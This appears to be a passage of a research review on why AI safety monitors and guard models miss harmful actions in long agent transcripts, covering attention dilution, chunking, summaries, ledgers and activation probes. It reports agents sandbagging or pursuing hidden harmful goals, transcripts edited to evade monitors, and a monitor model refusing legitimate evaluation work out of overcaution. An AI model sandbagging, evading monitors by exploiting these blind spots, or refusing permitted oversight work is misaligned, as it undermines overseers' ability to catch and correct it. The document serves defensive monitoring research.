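Most of the loss therefore depends on harmless text being present. The loss can't be split exactly into 18 points from length and 33 from dilution, because repeating the harmful text does more than increase its share of the input. Repetition also gives the guard hundreds of chances to detect the harm and puts a copy at both ends of the text, where detection is usually best. With only one chance, length alone might account for more than 18 points.

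Recall also fell with padding other than Wikipedia text. Average recall for six of the guards fell from 84% to 49% with source code as padding, and from 69% to 27% with chat conversations.

When the Wikipedia padding was on the same topic as the needle, the guards caught slightly more needles, by about 2 to 4 points on average, which is at odds with the experiment on similar text described above. Chen, Wu and Hu suggest that related text keeps the guard more likely to report a risk. If so, it may also cause more false alarms, but they give only unsafe recall for this comparison. Similar padding can evidently both compete with a needle and push the verdict towards unsafe, and these two experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in a transcript full of security work.

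### From attention to the verdict

A fall in attention to the evidence matters only if it changes the verdict. Chen, Wu and Hu traced the effect of this fall through six guard models in three steps. They started at the last token of the input, which the guard uses to compute its answer.

The attention that token gave to the needle, averaged over all heads and layers, fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest texts. This is much less than the 128-fold increase in text length, perhaps because some heads attend strongly to the needle, or because much of the attention goes to fixed parts of the prompt at any length.

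The next measurement was the margin, the output score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe". In all six guards, the margins on unsafe texts shifted towards "safe". In several guards, many margins fell below zero, where the verdict changes to "safe". Recall fell as a result. When copies of the needle filled the text, attention to the needle did not fall and the margins did not shift systematically. The 18-point loss on repeated needles therefore probably had a different cause.

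Attention to the needle, margin and recall were closely correlated across the six guards and eight lengths. After correcting for the shared trend with length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. Where attention to the needle was lower than expected, margin and recall also tended to be lower. These correlations do not show that one caused the other, a limitation stated in the paper. Some guards may simply be better than others on all three measures.

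#### Heads that favour the needle

The attention that reaches the needle is concentrated in a few heads. In each guard, the 5% of heads that attended to it most accounted for 28% to 52% of all attention to it. To find heads that respond specifically to unsafe text, Chen, Wu and Hu divided each head's attention per needle token by its attention per padding token, and selected the 5% of heads that ranked highest on this ratio across all lengths. Most of these heads are in the middle and later layers.

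These heads mostly exist before a developer turns a general model into a guard. The ranking of heads by attention to the needle was similar in each guard and the general model it came from. Fine-tuning mainly strengthened the leading heads, so much of a guard's ability to find passages in long texts comes from the general model, even if the guard was trained only on short ones.

#### What happened when the researchers changed the attention

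Interventions give better evidence of cause than correlations do. In one experiment, researchers hid all the padding in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words, so the guards could attend only to the needle and the fixed parts of the prompt. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the researchers instead left an equal amount of padding visible and hid the needle, the guards still flagged 24.0% of the texts. Those flags were false alarms because nothing harmful was visible, and some of the correct flags on the full texts may also have been unrelated to the needle.

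In a more specific test, the researchers multiplied the final token's attention to the needle by 2, 4 or 8, only in the selected heads. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in an equal number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

These heads' attention to the needle therefore influences the verdict. But increasing it eightfold recovered only a small part of what the guards had lost, so dilution in these heads at the last token cannot explain most of the decline. The rest may come from other heads or from earlier tokens. For instance, a token just after the needle can encode that something harmful has appeared, and later tokens can then attend to that token instead of the needle.

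### Sharpening selected heads

A guard in use has no label that marks the needle, so nobody can multiply its attention directly. Chen, Wu and Hu instead divided all the scores in the selected heads by a number τ below one, usually called the temperature:

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / (τ√d)) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / (τ√d))

Dividing the attention scores by τ multiplies every gap between them by 1/τ. In the worked example, τ = 0.5 would raise the gap D from 3 to 6 and the needle's share of attention at 500,000 tokens from 0.2% to 3.9%. With τ = 0.3, D would be 10 and the share 69%.

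With τ = 0.5 in 10% of the heads, the method raised the six guards' average F1 score from 40 to 56 on texts of 32,000 words, but made almost no difference at 250 words. F1 combines recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). In the full version, the guard first processes each text normally, then reprocesses only those it classified as safe, using settings chosen for their length. The main score, averaged over five benchmarks and six guards, rose from 62 to 74.

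The gains ranged from about 1 point for PolyGuard, which already performed fairly well on long texts, to 28 points for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron guards. On the researchers' own benchmark, the false positive rate rose from 17% to 22%, though it fell on the two other benchmarks that included harmless texts. The second reading multiplied the number of tokens processed by 1.5 to 1.8. Splitting the text and judging each part separately produced larger gains but required more computation.

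Choosing the right heads appears to be essential. When Gao and colleagues changed the temperature of a question-answering model without selecting heads, even a small change, to τ = 0.9, reduced accuracy for every mixture of padding. They suggest that a model trained at τ = 1 depends on that setting. A more basic limit is that sharpening favours whichever token has the highest score. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) notes that a lower temperature makes attention more sensitive to noise in the scores. If a padding token scores higher than the needle, sharpening moves attention further from the evidence, and a longer text contains more padding tokens that might score higher.

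A related method makes the scores depend on length. If a model multiplies its scores by c·ln L, for a constant c, the factor e^D in the formula becomes L^(cD), which grows as fast as the padding when cD = 1. Gollapudi and colleagues scaled scores with the logarithm of the number of documents and also limited how many documents certain layers could attend to. With both changes, their model named the right document for 20.0% of queries at about a million tokens, up from 0.2%. An ordinary search system based on the same model reached 20.2%, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty came from the task itself.

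### Losses that dilution does not explain

The formula has no term for the needle's position, but D varies with position, so a monitor detects a harmful passage better at some points in the transcript than at others. Language models tend to use information at the start and end of a text and neglect the middle. Liu and colleagues (2024) called this "lost in the middle".

Guard models also often miss more evidence in the middle of a text than at its ends. In *LongGuard*, recall on prompts was 7 points higher at the ends than in the middle for texts of 250 words, and 31 points higher for texts of 16,000 words. But two of the guards showed little or no difference, and Hong and colleagues found no notable effect of position when they placed a fact at 11 different points in a long text and asked 18 general models about it. The size of the effect therefore depends on the model and the task.

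Position also matters for Martin and Roger's finding that monitors recognised an obvious harmful command if the transcript stopped right after it. Dilution alone is unlikely to explain why detection recovered, because halving a 500,000-token transcript would raise the needle's share in the worked example only from 0.2% to 0.4%. More probably, recent text receives higher scores, which makes D larger for a command the model has just read.

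#### When the model can find the evidence

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) pose a more serious challenge to dilution. They put a short problem at the start of the input, then padding, then the question. In a separate run, they checked whether the model could find the problem and question by asking it to copy them word for word. With padding up to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than without padding.

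Copying a passage when asked is not the same as attending to it while solving a problem, so this result alone leaves room for dilution. Three further experiments changed the padding or the position of the evidence:

| Set-up, with up to 30,000 tokens of padding | Result in Llama and Mistral, two small open models |
|---|---|
| Whitespace between the evidence and the question | Accuracy fell by at least 7 points on every task, and by 48 points for Llama on simple sums |
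| Whitespace before the evidence, with the question right after it | Accuracy fell by up to 20 points |
| Padding masked, so that the model could not attend to it at all | Accuracy fell by 8 to 50 points, depending on the task |

The masked padding result is the strongest argument against dilution as a complete explanation. Masked tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator, so the evidence loses no attention to them. The padded problem therefore differs from the short one only in the distance between the evidence and the question.

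Distance cannot explain the result of the second experiment, because the question came right after the evidence, but the whitespace was still visible and could take some attention. Neither experiment removed both distance and dilution, so together they show that dilution is not the only problem but do not quite prove that length does harm by itself. Du and colleagues connect their results to a bias from training, where some positions and distances appear much more often than others.

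Three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were more robust to whitespace. Eleven of their 12 results at 30,000 tokens ranged from a 7-point loss to a 6-point gain. In the other, a Claude model lost 68 points on multiple-choice questions. If unfamiliar distances cause the losses, better training on long texts should reduce them, and these results are at least compatible with that.

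The experiments by Gao and colleagues also suggest that attention share alone does not determine accuracy. The researchers shortened a text from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the proportion of similar passages at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy improved as the text became shorter but was nearly the same for all three proportions. Under the dilution formula with their average gaps, going from 20% to 80% similar text should reduce the needle's share by a factor of about four, almost as large an effect as the change in length. This comparison is rough because the gaps varied with the mixture.

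The report by Hong and colleagues, often cited as evidence that length is harmful, does show this across many models. They gave 18 models 306 questions about a user's past conversations, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All model families did much better with the short version. Reasoning improved results on both versions, but a gap remained. Only the long version required the models to find the relevant parts, so the comparison can't show whether they failed to find the evidence or failed to use it.

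Hong and colleagues also found that performance fell faster with length when the question and the needle were less similar in meaning, as the formula predicts if a weaker match produces a smaller D. This could matter for monitors, because a general instruction to look for harmful actions has little in common with the text of any particular command. But all 18 models found the needle more easily when the sentences of the padding were in random order. Simple dilution gives no reason to expect this, because shuffling changes neither the length of the text nor the words in it. Hong and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism behind these results.

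Long inputs can also change what a model does when it is unsure. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that four large open models gave up or offered uncertain answers more often as their context grew during long search tasks. For a monitor, giving up might mean reporting that nothing is wrong. The shift towards "safe" verdicts in LongGuard would be as consistent with this explanation as with dilution.

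A model that can find evidence in a long text but cannot use it well there should do better if the evidence is moved into a short text. Du and colleagues asked Mistral to write out the relevant passage and then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only that passage. On mathematics problems padded with about 26,000 tokens, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. A monitor could similarly quote suspicious actions and judge them in a new prompt, but this would not help with actions it missed. For a linked violation, it would also have to quote the instruction that makes the action harmful.

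### From small guard models to frontier monitors

The arithmetic of dilution applies to any head that uses the ordinary softmax, however large the model, but the size of the gap D is an important unknown. A larger model with more training on long texts may produce much bigger gaps, and the gap needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, so dilution will not necessarily make a frontier monitor fail at 500,000 tokens. Outsiders cannot measure the gaps in Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro because the companies have not released the weights.

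LongGuard's numbers apply less well to agent transcripts than its mechanism does. Most of its guard models have 4 to 12 billion parameters, and developers train such models almost entirely on short texts. The needles were harmful requests and responses, which are often recognisable by their topic, whereas a harmful agent action can look like ordinary work. The longest texts were 32,000 words, less than a tenth the length of the transcript in the running example.

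Frontier monitors can also reason before they answer. Bansal and colleagues argue that reasoning cannot fix diluted attention, because each new token can take in information from the relevant evidence only in proportion to how much it attends to that evidence. They tested small Qwen3 models on two tasks that resemble monitoring: finding a one-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code, and finding one invalid entry in a bank's transaction log. Reasoning helped with short inputs, but its benefit almost disappeared with long ones.

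Yet reasoning usually raised recall in Martin and Roger's experiment. This is consistent with the theory, because each reasoning token has its own query, which may match the needle much better than the query from the prompt's final token. A monitor that has just written that it should check for changes to the firewall may give far more attention to commands that make such changes. Larger models may be better at producing such queries. Bansal and colleagues instead used a little extra training on each input to adjust the weights that compute the queries. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on two sets of general long-context tasks, but they did not try it on monitors.

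Dilution could explain the decline in frontier monitors, but so could difficulty using distant evidence. Some experiments can distinguish the two without access to a model's weights. Testers could fill a transcript with copies of a harmful action, or replace the harmless activity with whitespace, and measure how much of the decline remains. There appear to be no published results of either test on a frontier monitor, or of any test that measures attention while a monitor connects an action with an instruction hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

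## Reading a transcript in pieces

If harmless text draws attention away from a harmful passage, a monitor should do better when it reads less text at a time. Developers can split the transcript, carry a summary from one part to the next, or have one model collect evidence for another to judge. These methods can make an obvious harmful command easier to catch, but keeping an action together with the distant instruction that makes it harmful is much harder.

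### Independent chunks

Suppose a monitor splits the 500,000-token session in the running example into 100 chunks of 5,000 tokens. It judges each chunk in a separate call, without seeing the others, and then combines the results. Under the "any" rule, it flags the transcript if it flags at least one chunk. If it gives scores instead of verdicts, it gives the transcript the highest chunk score. For a given threshold, the two rules flag the same transcripts, because the highest score reaches the threshold exactly when at least one chunk's score does.

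The credentials upload near token 250,000 falls in one of the middle chunks. In the dilution formula, a 50-token needle with a gap of D = 3 gets 0.2% of the attention in the whole transcript but 17% in a 5,000-token chunk. Chunking also puts the upload within 5,000 tokens of the end of what the monitor reads, which should help because monitors detect recent actions better.

The command that changes the production database is in about the 90th chunk, and the instruction that forbids it is in the first. Each is ordinary on its own, so a monitor that judges both chunks correctly flags neither. A lower threshold would catch the command only if the monitor also flagged other database commands like it. Overlapping chunks help when a boundary cuts through a single action, but not when the two passages are about 90 chunks apart.

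Repeating the user's instructions at the top of every chunk improves monitoring with little extra compute, because the monitor receives the prohibition together with the command. The monitor could still miss a production address that the agent had learned from a configuration file, as Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code could.

### The price of combining by "any"

False alarms add up over chunks as they do over tool calls. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability p, and so passes it with probability 1 − p. If errors in different chunks are independent, the monitor passes all n chunks of a harmless transcript with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The false positive rate for whole transcripts is therefore

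1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With p = 1%, it is 63%.

Developers can compensate with a stricter threshold. Keeping the false alarm rate at 1% for a transcript of 100 chunks requires a p of about 0.01%, or one false alarm in 10,000 harmless chunks. The stricter threshold will also miss more harmful chunks. Requiring flags in at least two chunks would reduce the 9.5% to about 0.5%, but the monitor would miss nearly every harmful action that occupies only one chunk.

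Another option is to set the threshold on whole harmless transcripts, using the highest chunk score in each. This doesn't assume independence, but the threshold suits only transcripts of similar length. If it produces a 2% false positive rate on transcripts of 20 chunks, the formula predicts about 18% on transcripts of 200.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a session of legitimate security testing may look suspicious in many chunks for the same reason. Suppose p still averages 0.1%, but all the false alarms come from 5% of the transcripts, where the rate is 2% per chunk. The monitor then flags about 87% of those transcripts and none of the others, or 4.3% of all transcripts, compared with 9.5% if errors were independent. The overall rate cannot exceed n × p, here 10%, however the errors are distributed. Correlation usually lowers the overall rate, but it concentrates false alarms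 on the same kinds of work.

The "any" rule can also make recall look better than it is. Suppose one chunk out of 100 is harmful, the monitor catches it with a probability of 80%, and the false alarm rate p is 1% per harmless chunk. The monitor flags 93% of such transcripts, but in the extra 13 points it missed the harmful chunk and flagged a harmless one. A test that checks only the verdict on the transcript counts these cases as successes.

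Measurements in *LongGuard* show how far real errors can depart from the formula. The table gives false positive rates for harmless texts in chunks of 512 words, averaged over six guard models. The last column takes the rate per chunk implied by the two-chunk texts, 8.7%, and assumes independence:

| Length of text (words) | Chunks | Measured false positive rate | Rate predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
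| 1,000 | 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 4,000 | 8 | 22% | 52% |
| 16,000 | 32 | 30% | 95% |
| 32,000 | 64 | 35% | 99.7% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers built the texts. Each text's benchmark passage could look risky, but most chunks contained only prescreened padding and were much less likely to cause a false alarm. Averaging over good and bad guards also flattens the curve. Even so, the false alarm rate doubled between the shortest and longest texts in the table, and smaller chunks raised it further. With 64-word chunks, the guards wrongly flagged 75% of the 32,000-word texts.

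### Gains from chunking in tests

The full method in *LongGuard* limits these false alarms by choosing the chunk size based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. As with sharpening attention heads, the guard runs again only on texts it first classified as safe. Chunking raised the average score across six guards and five benchmarks by 22 points, from 62 to 84, while sharpening raised it by 13. Two of the benchmarks contain only harmful texts, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them, but the average gain on the other three was also 22 points.

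Chunking removed most of the decline with length. On the researchers' own benchmark, the guards' average F1 score without chunking fell from 83 at 250 words to 40 at 32,000 words. With chunking, it fell only from 85 to 79. Two of NVIDIA's Nemotron guards gained 40 points each over the five benchmarks, while Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, which had lost fewer points, gained less than 2.

These gains came with more computation and, on two of the three benchmarks, more false alarms. The false positive rate rose from 17% to 29% on the researchers' own benchmark and from 26% to 32% on another, but fell by one point on the third. The guards processed 1.4 times as many tokens as in a single reading for 250-word transcripts, and 2.9 times as many for 32,000-word transcripts. For the longer transcripts, the extra tokens equal nearly two more readings. Reading the transcript a second time accounts for at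 most one of these, and the rest is probably the guard's instructions, which must be repeated for every chunk.

The needles in this test resembled local violations. A small experiment in August 2026 tested chunking on real agent transcripts from MALT, a dataset by the evaluation organisation METR. The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, scored 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens, well within its context limit of one million tokens. In 260 of them the agent was sandbagging (deliberately doing less than it could), and the other 293 were harmless. The monitor read each transcript once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages, where the highest chunk score became the transcript's score.

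| What the agent did | Share of the whole-transcript monitor's misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Solved only part of the problem | about 93% |
| Imitated a weaker model | about 86% |
| Refused in various ways | about 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | few |
| Reasoned about aspects of the task that normal work does not require | none (neither method caught any of 53 cases) |
| Gave up although it could have continued | none (neither method caught any of 17 cases) |

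With chunking, the monitor missed only one transcript that it had caught when reading the whole, and chunking caused no false alarms. But the test used 293 harmless transcripts, so the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. The monitor scored the last two behaviours near zero under both methods, probably because it did not recognise them as sandbagging, which shorter input cannot correct.

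Dilution may not fully explain the gains. Chunking helped with short transcripts as well as long ones, and for most behaviours detection did not get worse as transcripts got longer. The maximum rule may have helped by giving the monitor several chances to produce a high score. The test also used only one chunk size and threshold. Most of the agents were following instructions to sandbag, so spontaneous sandbagging might look different.

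The absence of false alarms may not carry over to other monitors either. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), language models judged written reasoning either as a complete trace or step by step. When judging step by step, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged 82% of clean traces and Fable 5 flagged 3%. Average balanced accuracy was 61% for step-by-step judgement and 64% for complete traces, and the miss rates were 42% and 38%. The step-by-step monitors did not see the reasoning's conclusion, so these differences do not isolate the effect of reading in steps. The gap between the two models still suggests that developers have to measure how quickly false alarms accumulate for each monitor.

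### Reading in order with a running summary

A monitor can carry some context from one chunk to the next by reading the chunks in order and writing a summary as it goes. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) describes one such design. For each chunk, the prompt contains the user's original query, the summary so far and the chunk itself. The monitor scores how suspicious the agent's behaviour has been up to that point and writes a new summary that incorporates the old one.

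In the running example, the monitor can flag the credentials upload as soon as it reads the chunk containing the upload. Every prompt repeats the original query, so the monitor still has the developer's first instruction when it reaches the database command. It can therefore catch this linked violation even if the summary never mentioned the database.

The repeated query contains only what the user said at the start. If the developer forbids changes to the database in a later message, near token 40,000, or the agent reads the configuration file with the production address at that point, that detail has to remain in the summary through about 80 rewrites before it becomes relevant. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of preserving the detail, it would remain after all 80 only 45% of the time. With a 99.9% chance per rewrite, it would remain 92% of the time.

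These probabilities are hypothetical, and the real ones depend on how important a detail looks when the monitor first reads it. A database address in a configuration file, for example, is one of hundreds of harmless facts until the agent uses it. A short summary has to leave out most of those facts before it is clear which ones will matter.

In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify the same weakness in MAGE, a monitor that updates a written memory during the session. They limited this memory to 512 tokens and tested MAGE on LongSafety, a benchmark for safety in long texts. As the texts grew to more than 8,000 words, MAGE's safety rate, the benchmark's main score, fell from about 78% to 55%. The rate for their own method, TRACE, fell only from about 79% to 76%.

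The order of the text probably contributed to this difference. The researchers sorted the paragraphs from most to least relevant, so MAGE had to retain the important evidence while reading thousands of words of less relevant text. The same difficulty arises for a running summary when a session begins with an important instruction, but not when the evidence comes late.

### Compressing the whole transcript first

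TRACE (Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression) processes the whole transcript before selecting what matters. One language model, the compressor, reads the full transcript followed by 16 extra tokens. These tokens are trained to collect signs of harm from the text, and the compressor turns them into 16 vectors. A second model, the reader, receives the full transcript and the vectors, and estimates the probability that the transcript is unsafe. The vectors are meant to guide the reader's attention, while the original text preserves details that compression loses.

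In the running example, the extra tokens come after the whole session, so they can attend to both the first instruction and the database command. But the compressor and the reader must each process all 500,000 tokens at once, so dilution can affect both. Training may lead the extra tokens to give relevant passages much higher scores than other text. Hong, Wang and colleagues limited their inputs to 32,000 tokens, so it is unknown whether that would be enough at 500,000.

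In the main tests, TRACE had the highest accuracy on all three sets of agent transcripts with each of four base models. With Qwen3-8B, it reached 91.6% on the ASSEBench set, compared with 83.1% for MAGE and 80.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On R-Judge, where transcripts average two to three turns, its lead over fine-tuning was less than 3 percentage points. Results were less consistent in additional tests with other base models. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, TRACE reached 80.5% on R-Judge, compared with 90.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

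Removing the compressed vectors lowered accuracy on R-Judge from 93.4% to 47.9%, but it also removed nearly everything the system had learned, because the final classification layer is the only part of the reader that training changes. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same base model, without compression, reached 92.4%, which is a better indication of how much compression adds on short transcripts.

Gathering the evidence is not enough to prevent errors. In one case that TRACE missed, the user asked an agent to read an email. The email contained a request to send the user's flight details to another address, and the agent sent them. The case took only a few steps, so length can hardly explain the miss. TRACE more likely failed to recognise that the user had never authorised the agent to send anything. In another case, TRACE flagged an agent that set up a rule to turn off the user's home security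 system, although the user had asked for exactly that.

A person reviewing a flag also cannot tell from the 16 vectors which passages they reflect. Selecting evidence as text avoids this problem.

### Extracting passages before judging them

Extract-and-evaluate monitoring, which Arike and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses two monitors. The first reads the complete transcript and selects the steps that look suspicious. The second sees only these steps, in their original order, and gives the suspicion score. Judging a short selection should be easier than judging the whole transcript. Du and colleagues similarly found that a model solved a problem more easily when asked to write it out first.

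In the running example, the first monitor would probably select the credentials upload, and the second could then examine it in a page or two of text. The database command is harder to catch because it looks ordinary. The first monitor has reason to select it only if it connects the command with the developer's instruction while reading all 500,000 tokens. Even then, the second monitor must receive the instruction along with the command.

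The second monitor cannot detect harmful steps that the first doesn't select. If the first selects 90% of harmful steps and the second detects 90% of those it receives, overall recall is 81%. If a violation depends on two passages, and the first monitor selects each with an independent probability of 90%, the second receives both only 81% of the time, so recall for such violations falls to 73%.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested extract-and-evaluate monitoring with six inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The test set contained 1,037 transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 pursued a hidden harmful goal during system administration work. The benchmark's developers had revised these transcripts to make them look less suspicious to three other monitors and had removed the agent's reasoning. The researchers then classified 1,200 failures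 of the basic method:

| Type of failure | Cases | Cases corrected by adding hints |
|---|---|---|
| Did not detect the harmful action | 621 | 149 |
| Detected only part of the attack | 34 | 7 |
| Described the behaviour but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 63 |
| Identified the attack but scored it too low | 272 | 86 |

In 45% of the failures, the monitor found the harmful behaviour but misjudged it, so better ways of searching a long transcript would not fix these cases.

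The hints in the last column come mostly from conventional software, which annotates the transcript before either monitor reads it. The software marks steps that use the same file or other resource, so a monitor can follow a chain of actions across a long session. Security scanners flag risky patterns such as exposed credentials. A language model also reads only the user's request and lists what the request permits and forbids. Fixed rules then compare each action with this list.

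That list could catch the linked violation in the running example. It would include the ban on touching the production database, and the software could place a warning beside the command near token 450,000, so no model would have to use attention to connect the two passages. But this would work only if the software recognised that the command targets the production database, and if the ban was in the request from which the model made the list.

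For all six models, the version with hints had a higher AUROC than both the basic method and a single monitor that read only the agent's actions. It also had the highest recall at a 5% false positive rate for five of the six. Hints corrected about a quarter of the classified failures. Most of the remaining failures were errors of judgement, in which the monitors usually found the harmful action but explained it away or scored it too low. Ben-Levi and colleagues developed the method partly on other attacks from the same benchmark, so the gains could be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

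### A ledger of facts

A ledger uses a form instead of selected passages. One model reads the transcript and fills in specified facts, such as a restriction the user stated and the action the agent took. A second model judges only the completed form.

Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulated banking task, where an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. They inserted harmless email and file searches to extend some sessions beyond 50,000 tokens, and added one of four violations:

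- The agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the correct one.
- The agent pays the wrong person for a role that a file assigns to someone else.
- The agent splits a prohibited payment into several smaller ones.
- The agent spends money from a budget that the user had excluded.

All four are linked violations, because no single payment looks wrong without information from elsewhere in the session.

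An ordinary monitor read each session as a whole and scored it from 1 to 5. To measure how well it separated harmful sessions from harmless ones, the researchers subtracted the average score of the harmless sessions from that of the matching harmful ones. Beyond 30,000 tokens, the monitors tended to score harmless sessions higher than harmful ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was close to zero in sessions over 50,000 tokens. The ledger raised the difference to more than 1.5 points for most of the violations.

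The ledger helped all seven Claude models detect spending from an excluded budget, but the weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations. Some ordinary monitors refused the task. Haiku 4.5 refused to evaluate every split-payment session of up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it mistook the evaluation for a request to help with money laundering. The neutral wording of the ledger instructions prevented these refusals, but the resulting list of payments was sometimes so neutral that the judge did not recognise the violation.

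The 30,000-token figure may partly reflect how the researchers built the sessions. The originals were usually 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long, so longer versions could need much more artificial text. In the wrong-address sessions, artificial text rose from 10% of the total at 20,000 to 30,000 tokens to 47% at 30,000 to 40,000. But in the split-payment sessions it stayed at about 10% or less throughout, and the monitor became worse at separating harmful from harmless sessions there too, so artificial text cannot explain the whole effect.

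A more serious problem is that the two methods received different instructions. The ordinary monitor was told to look for suspicious behaviour in general, and its prompt stated that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious. The ledger model received separate instructions for each violation. For example, it had to quote the user's restriction and check whether the agent had respected it. For three of the four violations, the form also included a pass or fail verdict. The judge's instructions linked a pass to a score of 1 and a fail to a score of 4 or 5, so the ledger model had often already made the judge's decision.

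The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of a ledger from the benefit of knowing what to look for. A fairer test would give a single monitor the same specific instructions and the whole transcript. Xu's monitors also improved when they received an explicit rule, without any ledger. The ledger model still reads the full session at once, so it does not avoid dilution.

For the running example, a useful form would list the user's restrictions, the addresses that files identify as production, and the commands that changed a database, so that the judge's input had the instruction, the address and the command within a few lines. A monitor could also fill in the form chunk by chunk, adding entries without rewriting the old ones. This would reduce dilution and avoid the gradual loss of detail in a running summary, but the form would grow with the transcript, and Yang and colleagues did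 not test this approach. The developer would also have to know in advance which kinds of fact to record. If the form had no place for production addresses, the judge could not detect that the command near token 450,000 had changed the forbidden database.

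## Probes on a model's internal activations

Chunking, summaries and ledgers all require a language model to read the transcript again. An activation probe avoids this second reading because it scores vectors that the agent's own model has already computed. In the running example, the probe produces 500,000 scores, one per token, which a pooling rule reduces to a single score. The choice of rule largely determines whether a probe that works on short inputs also works on long ones.

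### Scoring each token

Every layer of a transformer has its own vector for each token. The developer of a probe chooses one layer, often near the middle of the model, and copies the vector xⱼ for each token j. A linear probe, the simplest kind, gives that token the score

sⱼ = w·xⱼ + b

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b so that a high score means the vector resembles those the model produces for harmful text. Some probes first pass the vector through a small neural network, which can detect patterns that a single weighted sum cannot.

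Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used probes to find prompts that asked Anthropic's models for help with biological weapons. They estimate that the probes add roughly 0.1% to the model's own computation, an illustrative figure because the company keeps the model's architecture secret. Their better linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% of the model's computation. But a probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier they tried. They note that averaging does worse on long inputs, where the dangerous part may be a tiny fraction of the text.

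### Pooling rules on a toy sequence

Most probes that researchers have tested on long inputs use one of five rules. Three of the rules can use several heads, each with its own weights, and the probe adds the heads' results together. The two rules based on attention also need a second score for each token, rⱼ, which determines the token's weight. The probe learns rⱼ separately from the harm score sⱼ.

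| Pooling rule | Score for a text of n tokens |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ |
| Exponential moving average | the largest Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = ½sⱼ + ½Eⱼ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 |
| Softmax attention (one head) | Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)sⱼ / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ) |
| Maximum per head | Σₕ maxⱼ sₕⱼ, where h numbers the heads |
| Maximum of rolling attention-weighted means (one head) | the largest Mₜ, where Mₜ is the softmax attention formula applied only to the ten tokens ending at t |

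Suppose a text contains one harmful token with s = 10 and r = 5, and every other token is neutral, with s = 0 and r = 0. The harmful token then has e⁵ ≈ 148 times the attention weight of a neutral one. The last column of the next table is for a harmless text of 500,000 tokens, in which one token happens to have s = 10 but has r = 0 like the rest. All probes have one head.

| Pooling rule | Harmful, 10 tokens | Harmful, 1,000 tokens | Harmful, 500,000 tokens | Harmless with a stray token |
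|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Exponential moving average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Softmax attention | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rolling attention | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 1.0 |

If a developer sets each probe's threshold at half its score for the 10-token text, the mean and softmax attention both miss the harmful token in the 1,000-token text. The mean divides the same signal by a larger number of tokens as the text grows. Softmax attention starts with a much stronger signal, but the added tokens dilute it, as they do in a monitor's attention heads.

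The other three rules catch the harmful token at every length, but the moving average and the maximum also flag the harmless text. Rolling attention does not, because a stray token with no extra attention weight counts for only a tenth of its window. A harmless token would cause a false alarm only if it had both a high harm score and enough attention weight to outweigh its neighbours.

Using the maximum token score causes more false alarms on longer texts, because they contain more tokens that could score high by chance. The "any" rule has the same problem with chunks. If the harm scores of neutral tokens were independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a maximum with a threshold of 5 would flag about 0.03% of harmless 1,000-token texts and 13% of harmless 500,000-token texts.

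### How strong a signal has to be

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) worked out in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* how much stronger a signal must become as a text gets longer for a classifier to keep finding it. In their model, a harmless text is L token vectors whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A harmful text is the same, except that a fixed vector has been added to R of the L tokens, at positions that vary from text to text. The magnitude of this added vector, θ, is the strength of the signal.

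Averaging over all tokens shrinks the signal to θR/L. The noise also shrinks, but only to 1/√L, so the ratio of signal to noise is

(θR/L) / (1/√L) = θR/√L

For a fixed R, the signal strength θ must therefore grow faster than √L for the error to vanish as texts get longer. If θ grows more slowly than √L, the best averaging classifier eventually does no better than always guessing the more common label.

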